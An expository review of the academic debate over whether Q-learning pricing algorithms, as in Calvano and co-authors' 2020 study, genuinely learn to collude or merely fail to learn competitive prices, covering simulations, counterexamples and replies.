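# Critiques of the finding by Calvano, Calzolari and co-authors that pricing algorithms learn to collude

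## What the 2020 experiment did and what its authors claimed

Algorithmic collusion is the possibility that pricing programs run by competing firms together keep prices high without anyone at the firms agreeing to it. Airlines and hotels have priced with software for decades, and online sellers and petrol stations now do too. Older programs follow rules written by a programmer, but some newer ones learn by trial and error, instructed only to maximize profit. Competition law forbids firms to agree on prices, but courts usually look for evidence that people communicated, and programs that learned on their own to keep prices high would leave none.

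Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested whether pricing algorithms could learn to collude by having simple learning algorithms compete in a simulated market. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, published in the American Economic Review and cited as Calvano et al. (2020), reports that the algorithms learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts. Other researchers have since asked whether the high prices are instead a failure to learn, whether the learned behaviour amounts to collusion, and whether firms could reach this outcome in a real market.

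### Why a high price is not yet collusion

The benchmark is the competitive price, or Bertrand-Nash price, at which no firm would gain by changing its own price if the firms competed only once. Any price above it is supracompetitive, but collusion is only one possible cause. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of firms that lobby the government for a price floor, which raises prices without collusion. On Harrington's definition, collusion requires a reward-punishment scheme, in which each firm keeps its price high because its rivals will keep theirs high if it does and cut them if it doesn't. In the simplest such scheme, every firm charges a high price until one of them undercuts it, and then all charge the competitive price permanently. Undercutting wins customers at first but sacrifices the high profits that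 would have followed, so a firm that values future profits enough keeps its price high.

Calvano and colleagues adopt this definition partly for a practical reason. An algorithm might charge a high price only because it has not discovered that a lower one would earn more. Firms would probably soon drop such a program, so competition authorities could ignore it. But a price that stays high because undercutting really is unprofitable is a problem for the authorities.

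Researchers could not tell from earlier simulations which of the two they were seeing. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated firms that choose how much to produce, with lower output leading to a higher price. With two firms, total output would be 24 units under competition and 18 under monopoly. The full results, reprinted in Waltman's 2011 thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, show that firms with a memory of the last period and an interest in future profit settled at 19.6 units on average. But at the same learning rate, firms with no memory settled at 20.8, and their joint profit was about three quarters of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

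Firms without memory cannot be colluding in Harrington's sense. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) had pointed out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* that an agent that does not remember a betrayal cannot punish it, which leaves mutual non-cooperation as the only equilibrium. In 2008 they called any joint profit above the competitive level "collusive", and their explanation for such profits needs no punishment. Both firms sometimes cut output in the same period by chance and discover that this raises their profits. They then rarely change course, because in this version of Q-learning a firm experiments less the better its favourite choice looks compared with the alternatives. When Waltman and Kaymak instead fixed the probability of experimenting, firms typically spent most of their time at the competitive outcome.

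Calvano and colleagues thought this looked like a failure to learn the best strategy. They added that the output cut was even larger without memory and foresight. This is true of the memoryless firms in markets of four or five but not in markets of two, though their doubt does not depend on it. In a later note, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call Waltman and Kaymak's result "spurious" collusion and suggest that exploration died out too fast for the firms to learn properly.

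### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of estimates, the Q-matrix. The table has a row for each possible state (here, the pair of prices the two firms charged last period) and a column for each price the algorithm can charge. The Q-value in each cell estimates the profit the algorithm will make now and in all later periods if it charges that price in that state and chooses as well as it can afterwards. Later profit is weighted less, according to the discount factor δ. At δ = 0.95, a unit of profit next period is worth 0.95 now.

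After each period the algorithm revises one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest Q-value in the state just reached)

The learning rate α fixes how far the new experience overwrites the old estimate.

Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period, and one algorithm now cuts its price to 1.58 while its rival stays at 1.78. Under the article's demand formula, the cut earns 0.355 this period, against 0.323 for staying at 1.78. Suppose the algorithm's Q-values (invented here, but of a realistic size) are 6.48 for the cut and 6.46 for staying, so it slightly prefers to cut. The highest Q-value in the next state is 6.20, which is low because the rival has tended to respond to such cuts by cutting too. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new Q-value for the cut is 0.85 × 6.48 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 5.508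 + 0.937 = 6.445. Because this is below 6.46, the algorithm will stay at 1.78 the next time both firms charge that price, unless it is exploring.

The algorithm has to explore, since it learns nothing about prices it never tries. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks a price at random; otherwise it picks the price with the highest Q-value. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time according to ε = exp(−βt), where t counts periods. With β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the value they use most, ε starts at 100 percent, drops to 67 percent after 100,000 periods and is below 2 percent after a million.

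Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, a single Q-learning algorithm in a stable environment finds the best strategy. There is no such guarantee when two algorithms learn against each other, because each one's environment changes as the other learns. The authors therefore had to run the simulations and check what the algorithms had learned.

### The simulated market

In the baseline, two identical firms sell similar but not identical products at a unit cost of 1. Demand follows a standard logit formula, so a firm's sales fall smoothly as its price rises, with some buyers switching to its rival and others buying nothing. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each algorithm chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price, and conditions its choice on both firms' prices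 in the previous period. This gives 225 states and a Q-matrix of 3,375 cells. The discount factor is 0.95.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. A session counted as converged once neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions converged, typically after hundreds of thousands of periods or more. To show that the outcome did not depend on a lucky choice of parameters, they repeated the sessions for 10,000 combinations of α and β.

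Calvano, Calzolari and co-authors measure the outcome by the profit gain, Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit), which is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

### What the algorithms learned

Across the parameter grid, Δ lay between 70 and 90 percent. Most of the closer analysis concerns one representative point, α = 0.15 and β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, where Δ averaged 85 percent. In 28 percent of sessions both firms settled on the same price, in 37 percent they settled on different prices, and in the rest prices cycled, mostly over two periods.

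To test whether the algorithms could have earned more, the authors took each algorithm's final strategy as given and calculated the best reply to it. In about half of the representative sessions, both algorithms were playing a best reply along the path that prices followed, and over all sessions the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 percent. They did less well off that path, and a pair very rarely had best replies for every state, including those it never visited.

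The main evidence for punishment comes from a forced price cut. After a session had converged, the authors overrode one algorithm for a single period, made it charge the price that would earn the most against the rival's current price, and then let both strategies resume. The rival then cut its own price, and prices climbed back, in most cases within 5 to 7 periods. For instance, from a common price of 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. The firm forced to cut its price lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average.

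Calvano and colleagues reported that the price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. The online appendix (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion*) gives a slightly lower figure for the baseline, 93.6 percent. Two further observations persuaded them that this was punishment. After a small forced cut, both algorithms went below the cut price before raising their prices again, which is hard to explain if the system merely drifts back to its resting point. Harsher reactions were also correlated with higher profits across the grid (0.76). Critics dispute this interpretation of the test.

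Calvano and co-authors then changed the market one feature at a time. Profit gains shrank with more firms but stayed well above zero, at 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. More firms also mean a much larger Q-matrix (over 750,000 cells with four), so each cell is explored less. When they let three firms explore more, the profit gain rose to 75 percent. The appendix has the other measures.

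| Market | Profit gain Δ | Both on a best reply | Forced cut does not pay | Length of punishment (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms (baseline) | 85% | 51% | 94% | 5.7 |
| Three firms | 64% | 18% | 88% | 11.7 |
| Four firms | 56% | 72% | 90% | 18.4 |
| Two firms, two-period memory | 57% | 37% | 44% | 24.0 |
| Third firm enters and leaves at random | 58% | 5% | 43% | 9.6 |

The last two rows deserve more attention than the article gives them. Profits there are about as high as with four firms, yet a price cut would have been profitable more often than not. Much of that profit is therefore hard to call collusive by the authors' own definition. They attribute the weak punishments under random entry to the size of the matrix and to uncertainty, both of which hamper learning, and note that more exploration restores some of the lost profit when memory is longer.

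### Two controls

If the algorithms price high because they learn badly, they should also price high where collusion is impossible. Calvano and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First they removed the algorithms' memory, so that none could react to a price cut. Profit gain fell to 18.5 percent. Some of that gain arises because the price grid does not contain the exact competitive price. Two firms that rounded it up to the next step would show a gain of about 12 percent. Still, both algorithms played the competitive equilibrium in only 27 percent of these sessions. The sessions with and without memory are also not quite comparable, because removing memory shrinks the Q-matrix from 3,375 cells to 15, which is far easier to learn, and the authors used a higher learning rate and a much faster decline in exploration.

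They then restored the memory and lowered δ, the weight the algorithms place on future profit. Punishment deters less when future profit counts for less, so collusion should fade. Δ did drop smoothly from over 80 percent to 16 percent at δ = 0.35, but below that it crept up again as δ approached zero. Theory does not predict this rise, because at δ = 0 no threat about the future can support a high price.

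Calvano and his co-authors believe the updating formula causes the uptick. Once the Q-values have settled, the weight of new profit relative to old information is α(1 − δ), which at α = 0.15 is 0.0075 when δ = 0.95 and 0.15 when δ = 0. The impatient algorithm therefore overwrites what it knows twenty times as fast, so it learns poorly while its rival is still exploring heavily. If they are right, the uptick is itself a small case of high prices without collusion. Because it remained small, they concluded that algorithms which price almost competitively when they have no alternative must have learned something more sophisticated when they price higher.

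### How far the claim went

Calvano and colleagues presented the work as a "proof-of-concept demonstration" and called any conclusions "necessarily tentative at this stage". They chose Q-learning because it is popular among computer scientists and has few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning, and they admitted they knew little about the software that firms actually use. They wrote that the findings "should probably ring an alarm bell" for competition policy. Authorities have been lenient towards collusion without communication partly because they think people find it very hard to achieve, but algorithms might not find it so hard.

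Their other writings that year were similarly balanced, but the emphasis shifted. In July, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) told competition lawyers in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the risk was real, that its seriousness was uncertain, and that the experimental evidence was "certainly not yet conclusive". In November, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), now including Harrington, judged in *Science* that enough evidence had accumulated to justify the concern, and proposed that the law should target the pricing rules algorithms learn.

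The article ends with a list of open issues. The market was highly stylized. The authors had added complications only one at a time, and had left out lasting shocks to a single firm's costs or demand, which would make it hard for a rival to tell whether a price cut was cheating or a response to a shock. The competing algorithms were all of the same class, which may make coordination easier. They also learned slowly, so the authors called for tests with faster algorithms and with ones that have some economic structure built in.

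## Are the high prices a failure to learn?

Calvano and colleagues had called for tests of algorithms with some economic structure built in. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes ran such tests in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022) and, at greater length, in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (2023). They found that the way an algorithm learns can push prices close to the monopoly level even where collusion is impossible.

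Their market is simpler than the one in the 2020 article. Two firms sell an identical product at a unit cost of 2. Buyers want one unit in total and will pay up to 10 for it, so the monopoly price is 10. They all buy from the cheaper firm, and if the prices are equal, the firms split the sales. The algorithms choose among 100 prices, and because these rise in steps of about 0.1, there are two competitive prices, 2.03 and 2.13. In the basic version the algorithms have no memory and δ is 0, so they cannot punish a price cut, and the prospect of punishment cannot affect their choices.

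Asker and colleagues compared two ways of learning. Under asynchronous updating, which Calvano and colleagues also used, an algorithm revises only the Q-value of the price it has just charged. Under perfect synchronous updating, it also observes its rival's price, calculates what every other price would have earned that period, and revises all its Q-values. Both versions use optimistic initialization instead of random exploration. Asker and colleagues drew the starting Q-values from between 10 and 20, although no price can earn more than 8. Any price the algorithm charges therefore earns less than its Q-value, which falls until another price has a higher one.

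With synchronous updating, all 100 simulated markets settled at a price of 2.13 after about 105 periods. With asynchronous updating, they took up to 4,600 periods and settled at a median price of 8.34, with a low of 5.06. The effect was weaker with more competitors. Under asynchronous updating, 71.5 percent of markets with three firms ended above the competitive price, compared with 12.1 percent of markets with five.

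### How an algorithm misses a profitable price cut

Suppose the firms in this market can charge only 8 or 7. If both charge 8, they earn 3 each. If only one charges 7, it takes all the sales and earns 5, while its rival earns nothing. If both charge 7, they earn 2.5 each. Charging 7 is more profitable whatever the rival does, so 7 is the competitive price.

Now suppose each algorithm's Q-values are 3 for charging 8 and 2.6 for charging 7. Each last tried 7 when its rival was also charging 7. Both now charge 8 and earn 3, so their Q-values do not change. The estimate of 2.6 is out of date, since cutting to 7 while the rival charges 8 would earn 5. But an asynchronous algorithm would have to charge 7 to find this out, and it won't do so while 8 has the higher Q-value, so both can stay at 8 forever.

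A synchronous algorithm corrects the error without charging 7. At a learning rate of 0.1, it raises the Q-value of 7 to 0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.84 after one period and to 3.06 after two, and then cuts its price. Random exploration could help an asynchronous algorithm too, but charging 7 once would raise the estimate only to 2.84. If the rival also tried 7 in that period, the estimate would fall slightly.

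Asker and colleagues prove that, at δ = 0, synchronous updating can settle only at a competitive price, whereas asynchronous updating can settle at any price on the grid. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, object that the second proof relies on unreasonably low starting Q-values. They drop that assumption and still show that two algorithms can stay at any shared price once they have stopped exploring. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) contains a proof for any number of firms and gives a minimum probability that high prices emerge when experimentation is bounded. It classifies this lock-in as spurious collusion, a term Calvano and colleagues introduced.

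### Adding a little economic reasoning

Perfect synchronous updating requires a firm to know its rival's price and the market's demand. Asker and colleagues therefore tried a weaker version, in which the algorithm knows only its own cost, its own sales, and that a higher price never attracts more buyers. For example, if its unit cost is 2 and it sells one unit at 5, it can infer that it would have sold at most one unit at 6 and earned at most 4. If the Q-value of 6 is above 4, the algorithm lowers it. It can also infer that it would have earned at least 2 by charging 4, so it raises the Q-value of 4 if that is below 2.

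This lowered the median price from 8.34 to 2.13, with a maximum of 3.84. Random experiments were much less effective. Asker and colleagues added them to the asynchronous algorithm for 10,000 periods, and in the most intensive version the algorithm still picked a random price 40 percent of the time at the end. The median price fell only to 4.15, about twice the competitive level.

They then gave the algorithms a one-period memory and a δ of 0.95, as in the 2020 article, and reduced the number of prices to 25.

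| Updating rule | Median price, no memory, δ = 0 | Median price, memory, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| With knowledge that demand slopes downward | 2.13 | 7.50 |
| Perfect synchronous | 2.13 | 6.25 |

Even perfect synchronous updating now leaves prices well above the competitive level, which is at most 2.51 on this grid. The algorithm can calculate what a price cut would earn today, but later profits depend on how both firms behave in a situation they never reach. Its estimate of those later profits may stay wherever the starting values or early experiments left it. If that estimate is low enough, it deters a price cut just as a real threat of punishment would.

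Asker and colleagues accept that such threats can keep prices high, but doubt that punishment explains most of the increase. They gave asynchronous algorithms a memory but kept δ at 0, so the threat of punishment could not deter price cuts. The median price was still 8.75, more than four fifths of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price.

Their results also weaken the argument that firms would soon drop an algorithm that prices high by mistake. When one firm used synchronous updating and the other did not, both ended at 2.13. A firm with the crude algorithm would therefore gain nothing by switching to synchronous updating, though a program designed to exploit Q-learners might do better.

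### Batteries and imperfect exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, reached a similar diagnosis in a market for a storable good. They mainly study a few battery operators that buy electricity, store it and sell it later, profiting from the difference between the buying and selling prices. Heavy trading narrows that difference, so all the operators gain if they all trade less. The algorithms' only inputs are past market prices and their own payoffs, which makes it hard to tell which rival has started trading more. They still quickly learned behavior that looked collusive.

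Abada and Lambin argue that the high prices could come from imperfect exploration and need not reflect any sophistication. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) reports that, in the first version of their work, they found that the outcome became more competitive with more participants, and also when exploration leaned towards competitive choices. The second finding fits their explanation, since the algorithms apparently chose differently once they had tried the alternatives more often. It is not conclusive, because competitive behaviour can also be an equilibrium in a repeated market, and biased exploration might steer the algorithms towards it.

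They tested two remedies and found that a regulator could discipline the market either by requiring decentralized learning or by intervening while the algorithms learn. Both remedies change how the algorithms are trained, so the regulator would not have to prove what strategy they have adopted.

### The authors' reply

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that Asker and colleagues' high prices came from optimistic initialization (*Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, 2021; revised in 2023 as *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*). To isolate the effect, they ran algorithms with each mode of exploration in a market like Asker and colleagues', but with a unit cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 possible prices. For random exploration, they started each Q-value at a neutral level, the average payoff against a rival that prices at random.

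Without memory, the randomly exploring algorithms almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest price above cost. Those with optimistic initialization settled much higher. When Calvano and colleagues added a one-period memory, optimistic initialization still produced high prices even with δ close to 0. Under random exploration, prices were competitive at low δ and rose as δ increased, until the algorithms earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. Forced price cuts triggered punishment under random exploration at high δ, but not under optimistic initialization when the algorithms lacked memory or had a δ near 0.

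This is a good answer to the δ = 0 results. Asker and colleagues' own figures support it, since adding random exploration lowered prices in their simulations. But the answer also undermines a robustness check in the 2020 article, in which Calvano and colleagues set the starting Q-values high, switched random exploration off and found almost perfect collusion. According to their later explanation, that method can produce high prices whether or not the algorithms are colluding.

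Calvano and colleagues' objection to synchronous updating is less convincing. They correctly point out that a programmer has to supply such algorithms with knowledge of the market, so the algorithms do not learn entirely on their own, but the version given only the information that demand slopes downward needs very little. They also write that Asker and colleagues told the algorithms to expect competitive behaviour from rivals, but Asker and colleagues describe an algorithm that calculates its profits against the price the rival actually charged. Their stronger point is that high prices persist under synchronous updating if δ is high, although Asker and colleagues would not attribute all of that to punishment.

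The reply does not address Abada and Lambin's argument. Its 2021 version lists their work in a footnote, and its 2023 version omits it. They argue that algorithms explore imperfectly, which could be true of random exploration too. Xu and Zhao count Abada and Lambin's article among those in which algorithms without memory reached collusive outcomes, and most of those articles used random exploration. Calvano and colleagues did report a relevant result in 2020, that more exploration raised profits in markets with three firms. If too little exploration caused the high prices, more exploration should have lowered them.

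### Mistakes that two algorithms share

Calvano and colleagues draw on Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) to explain how Q-learning gets stuck. That paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studies the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would be better off if both cooperated. The two-price market above is an example, with 8 as cooperation and 7 as defection. Algorithms without memory ought to learn to defect, but Banchio and Mantegazza showed that they may alternate between cooperating and defecting.

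Suppose both algorithms currently favour 7. They charge it in almost every period, so its Q-value quickly falls towards 2.5. Charging 8 against a rival at 7 would earn nothing, but they seldom try it, so the Q-value of 8 hardly changes. Once the Q-value of 7 drops below that of 8, both go back to 8. They stay there until one of them experiments with undercutting and finds it more profitable, and then the process starts again. Each algorithm ends up comparing the profit of 3 when both charge 8 with the profit of 2.5 when both charge 7, so it favours 8. The profit of 5 from being the only one to undercut has little effect on this comparison.

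Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. It disappears if the algorithms explore more, start from neutral Q-values or update synchronously. Calvano and colleagues therefore see it as a problem only for algorithms that explore too little or start with inflated expectations.

### High prices with random exploration and no memory

Xu and Zhao's simulations suggest that the problem is wider. Their algorithms have no memory, explore at random and start from neutral Q-values. They compete in a market with no costs, where buyers pay up to 1 and the possible prices run from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At δ = 0, the average final price never exceeded 0.20 at any of the learning and exploration rates tested. At δ = 0.95, the average stayed above 0.69 for every learning rate up to 0.8.

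Algorithms without memory cannot punish, so a price that rises with δ can come from poor learning, even though Calvano and colleagues treat it as a sign of genuine collusion. Xu and Zhao add that the memoryless algorithms in the 2020 article had a δ of 0. If so, their profits may have been low because they put no weight on the future, not because they lacked memory. The 2023 note gives no δ for its memoryless algorithms, but its learning and exploration rates lie within the range Xu and Zhao tried, so a low δ probably explains why its prices came out near 1.07.

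Xu and Zhao trace the effect to the updating formula. Each update adds δ times the highest Q-value, whichever price the algorithm has charged. During heavy early exploration, this pulls all the Q-values towards the same level, about 6.5 in their example. At δ = 0.95, winning the whole market forever at a price p is worth p/(1 − δ), or 20p, which is less than 6.5 for any price below about 0.33. If an algorithm undercuts its rival to 0.2, the Q-value of 0.2 therefore sinks below the others, even though the algorithm is making all the sales, and it switches to another price. The rival also changes its price, since it is selling nothing, and the price war ends.

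Sometimes both algorithms then jump to the same high price. Sharing the market at a price p is worth 10p, which exceeds 6.5 when p is above 0.65, so both have reason to keep that price. By then exploration has almost ended, and neither is likely to discover that undercutting would earn more. As a check, Xu and Zhao raised the lowest price the algorithms could charge. Once that minimum passed roughly 0.33, the algorithms settled close to it.

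On this account, exploration can start price wars, but it also inflates the Q-values that cause them to end early. That profit rises with more exploration in the three-firm markets is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than it first appears.

Xu and Zhao also prove that if memoryless algorithms explore forever at a very low rate, they will spend almost all their time at the competitive price. The high prices in their simulations therefore result from insufficient learning. The proof does not cover algorithms with memory, and Xu and Zhao leave open whether memory makes genuine collusion possible. In their simulations, though, adding memory raised prices only when δ was below 0.65 and lowered them at higher values, where collusion should be easiest.

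Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, makes a similar argument about the market used in the 2020 article, and reports that algorithms without memory price above the competitive level there too. Calvano and colleagues also found a small excess without memory, so this result counts against them only if Lambin's excess is much larger. Lambin attributes the high prices to the algorithms experimenting at the same time. Each one forms its Q-values while its rival is pricing largely at random, and these values persist after both have stopped experimenting, when they no longer match what the prices earn. Lambin argues that the apparent punishments have the same origin and do not cause the high prices.

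High profits can come from poor learning or from punishment, depending on the market. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated algorithms that trade on private information about an asset. The algorithms learned to punish rivals that traded too aggressively, but only in markets with little random trading by others. Even in markets with a lot of random trading, a shared learning bias made them all trade cautiously, which kept profits high without any threat of punishment.

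Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, calculated whether the algorithms in the 2020 article, which had memory and a high δ, were missing profits. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, stopped the learning and worked out the most profitable response to each algorithm's strategy. In all but one pair, at least one algorithm could have earned more by behaving differently. The best alternative raised profit by 17.5 percent on average.

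This is hard to reconcile with the average loss of 0.2 percent in the 2020 article. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most of their pairs for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts and used the original stopping rule for only five pairs. If the original procedure produces a similar figure, then algorithms that explore at random also miss large profits, and optimistic initialization is not the only cause of the failure to learn.

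## Do the learned strategies amount to collusion?

The 2020 article's main evidence that the threat of punishment keeps prices high came from forcing one algorithm to cut its price. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and then prices recovered. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that this pattern does not prove collusion. They reduced the market to two prices so that they could list every strategy the algorithms might learn.

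The figures below from den Boer and his co-authors come from their December 2022 working paper, in which they concluded that the 2020 simulations do not show Q-learning systematically learning to collude. In the abstract of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, they wrote that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective.

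### Two prices and sixteen strategies

The firms face another prisoner's dilemma, with the same demand and costs as in the 2020 article. Each firm can charge either the monopoly price of 1.925, labelled C for "comply", or the competitive price of 1.473, labelled D for "defect". If both charge C, each earns 0.3375, and if both charge D, each earns 0.2229. If only one charges D, it earns 0.3679 and its rival earns 0.1180.

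With two possible prices, C and D, an algorithm that remembers one period needs a price for each of four situations, so it has 16 possible strategies. Den Boer and colleagues write each strategy as four letters, which give the firm's price after both firms charged C, after only the rival charged D, after only the firm itself charged D, and after both charged D. Two firms can form 256 pairs of strategies, few enough for a computer to check them all. With fifteen prices, the number of pairs has 530 digits.

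They count a pair as an equilibrium if each strategy is the best reply to the other in all four situations, taking into account that the rival sometimes picks a price at random. Only three pairs can qualify, and in each, both firms use the same strategy. The table gives the results for δ = 0.95.

| Strategy used by both firms | Letters | Equilibrium when | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | DDDD | at any ε | 3.6% |
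| Grim trigger | CDDD | ε is below 0.515 | 2.4% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | CDDC | ε is below 0.292 | 41% |
| Any other pair | – | never | about 53% |

Under grim trigger, both firms charge C until one undercuts, and then both charge D permanently. Under win-stay-lose-shift, a firm repeats its price after a good profit (0.3375 or 0.3679) and switches after a bad one, so if one firm undercuts, both charge D in the next period and return to C in the one after. These two strategies are the only equilibria with a reward-punishment scheme. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), which also studies Q-learning in a simplified market, reports that the most successful algorithms in that market learn win-stay-lose-shift.

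Neither collusive equilibrium exists while the algorithms are still exploring heavily. A firm has a reason to charge C only if its price today affects what its rival charges tomorrow, and a rival that picks prices at random does not respond. Random pricing also raises the immediate gain from charging D. Switching from C to D adds 0.030 to the firm's profit when the rival charges C, but 0.105 when the rival charges D. Den Boer and colleagues prove that, for any number of prices, when ε is close enough to 1 the only equilibrium is for both firms to charge the best price against a random rival in every situation. On the 2020 article's grid of fifteen prices, that price is about 1.58.

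### How often the algorithms reach a collusive equilibrium

Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with α = 0.15, as in the 2020 article, but let exploration fade faster (β = 10⁻⁴) because there were fewer prices to try. At that rate, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium after 6,633 periods and win-stay-lose-shift after 12,308. Almost no pair played win-stay-lose-shift before then.

Many pairs never reached it. Most algorithms favour D at that stage, so both charge C only if both pick it at random in the same period. The chance of this is about 2 percent when win-stay-lose-shift first becomes an equilibrium, and less than 0.01 percent by period 40,000. Even one such coincidence may not be enough, because if only one algorithm comes to favour C, its rival undercuts it and the Q-value of C falls again.

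In the end, both firms charged C about 75 percent of the time. The two collusive equilibria account for at most 43 percentage points of this, so much of the high pricing came from pairs that were not in equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that the algorithms do not "systematically" learn to collude, taking "systematically" to mean that every run should end in collusion. This is a strict reading, and a competition authority would presumably worry about a program that colluded in two runs out of five.

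The share of pairs that reached one of the two collusive equilibria also depends on how quickly exploration fades. It was 54 percent when exploration faded ten times as slowly and 16 percent when it faded ten times as fast. It is therefore true of the main simulation that more than half of pairs fail to reach a collusive equilibrium, but not of Q-learning in general, even with two prices.

Requiring a best reply in all four situations also excludes some pairs that most economists would call collusive. Suppose both firms play tit-for-tat (CDCD), copying the rival's last move. They stay at C, and neither gains by undercutting, because the rival would respond with D. But if one did undercut, they would then take turns undercutting each other, and either could earn more by charging C and ending the sequence. Tit-for-tat is therefore not a best reply in every situation, so den Boer and colleagues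 would count this pair among the 53 percent, even though the threat of punishment keeps its prices high.

### A price cut that only looks punished

The stronger part of their critique is a counterexample to the forced-cut test. Suppose firm 1 plays CCDC, firm 2 plays CDCC, and both start at C. The table shows what happens if a researcher forces one firm to charge D in period 1 and then lets both strategies resume.

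| Period | Prices if firm 1 cuts (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 1's profit | Prices if firm 2 cuts (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | 0.3375 | C, C | 0.3375 |
| 1 | D, C | 0.3679 | C, D | 0.3679 |
| 2 | D, D | 0.2229 | C, C | 0.3375 |
| 3 | C, C | 0.3375 | C, C | 0.3375 |

When firm 1 cuts its price, firm 2 charges D in period 2, and both firms return to C in period 3. Firm 1 gains 0.3679 − 0.3375 = 0.0304 in period 1 and loses 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146 in period 2. The cut loses money if δ × 0.1146 > 0.0304, or δ > 0.2653. Two firms playing win-stay-lose-shift would charge the same prices after this cut, so a researcher who saw only this test would conclude that the firms were colluding.

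But under CCDC, firm 1 does not punish a price cut. It charges C after its rival has undercut it, so firm 2 can cut its price for a period and keep the extra 0.0304. Firm 2 could also charge D permanently and earn 0.3679 in every period, 9 percent more than before, while firm 1 earned 0.1180. Firm 2's price is high only because it is missing a profitable opportunity, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

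The counterexample shows that a researcher cannot infer a collusive equilibrium from the price pattern alone, however many prices there are. Den Boer and colleagues add that the 2020 article mostly reports averages, which could hide sessions where the rival did not cut its price. They ask for a formal definition of a reward-punishment scheme, a count of the sessions that satisfy it, and tests with permanent price changes. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar pattern with price cuts lasting five periods, but they had not tested permanent cuts.

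The 2020 results suggest that such lopsided pairs made up at most about 10 to 13 percent of sessions. The two algorithms in the baseline were identical in design, so chance decided which of them ended up undeterred. A test that forces one firm to cut its price would therefore pick the undeterred one about half the time, and the cut would then be profitable. The forced cut was profitable in fewer than 5 percent of cases according to the article, and in 6.4 percent according to its online appendix. Doubling these figures gives the estimate for all lopsided pairs.

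With two prices, forcing each firm to cut in turn would fully expose the problem. If both firms respond to a cut with D, any period in which a firm earns 0.3679 is followed by one in which it earns at most 0.2229, and at δ = 0.95 no series of cuts is profitable. With fifteen prices, a firm has many more ways to undercut, and one of them might be profitable even if no one-period cut is.

### Whether the 2020 sessions contain deterrence

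Calvano and colleagues had already tested for all of those ways. Their best-reply calculation covers every possible response to the rival's final strategy, including undercutting repeatedly or returning to the high price at a well-chosen moment. In 50.5 percent of the representative sessions, each algorithm's strategy was a best reply to the other's.

Den Boer and colleagues object that the 2020 article does not report how many of these equilibria included punishments. But at prices this high, the equilibria must have included them. The profit gain in these sessions averaged 85 percent, and at such prices undercutting raises profit immediately. From a common price of 1.78, for example, a cut to 1.58 raises a firm's profit that period by about 10 percent. If the firm still cannot gain by undercutting, its profit must fall later, which can happen only if its rival reacts to the cut.

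This reasoning also deals with a problem that Courthoud (2021) points out in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*. Algorithms can learn schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions, in which a firm that cuts its price then punishes itself. In a forced-cut test, the firm returns to its learned strategy after the cut, so self-punishment could make the cut look unprofitable. The best-reply calculation lets the firm depart from that strategy. If its rival never reacts, the firm's best reply is to keep undercutting, so the pair fails the best-reply test.

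When both firms settled on constant prices, 67 percent of sessions passed. The rate was 29 percent when prices cycled over two periods and 2.5 percent when the cycles were longer. Calvano and colleagues think some sessions failed because the ideal price lay between two steps of the grid. The average loss of 0.2 percent suggests some deterrence in the sessions that failed, since a firm whose rival never reacted could earn about 10 percent more by undercutting a price of 1.78 in every period.

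All of this depends on the 2020 calculation being right. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average missed profit of 17.5 percent in the same market, which is closer to what one would expect if the rivals hardly reacted. Running their calculation on many sessions trained exactly as in 2020 would settle more of this dispute than more experiments with forced price cuts.

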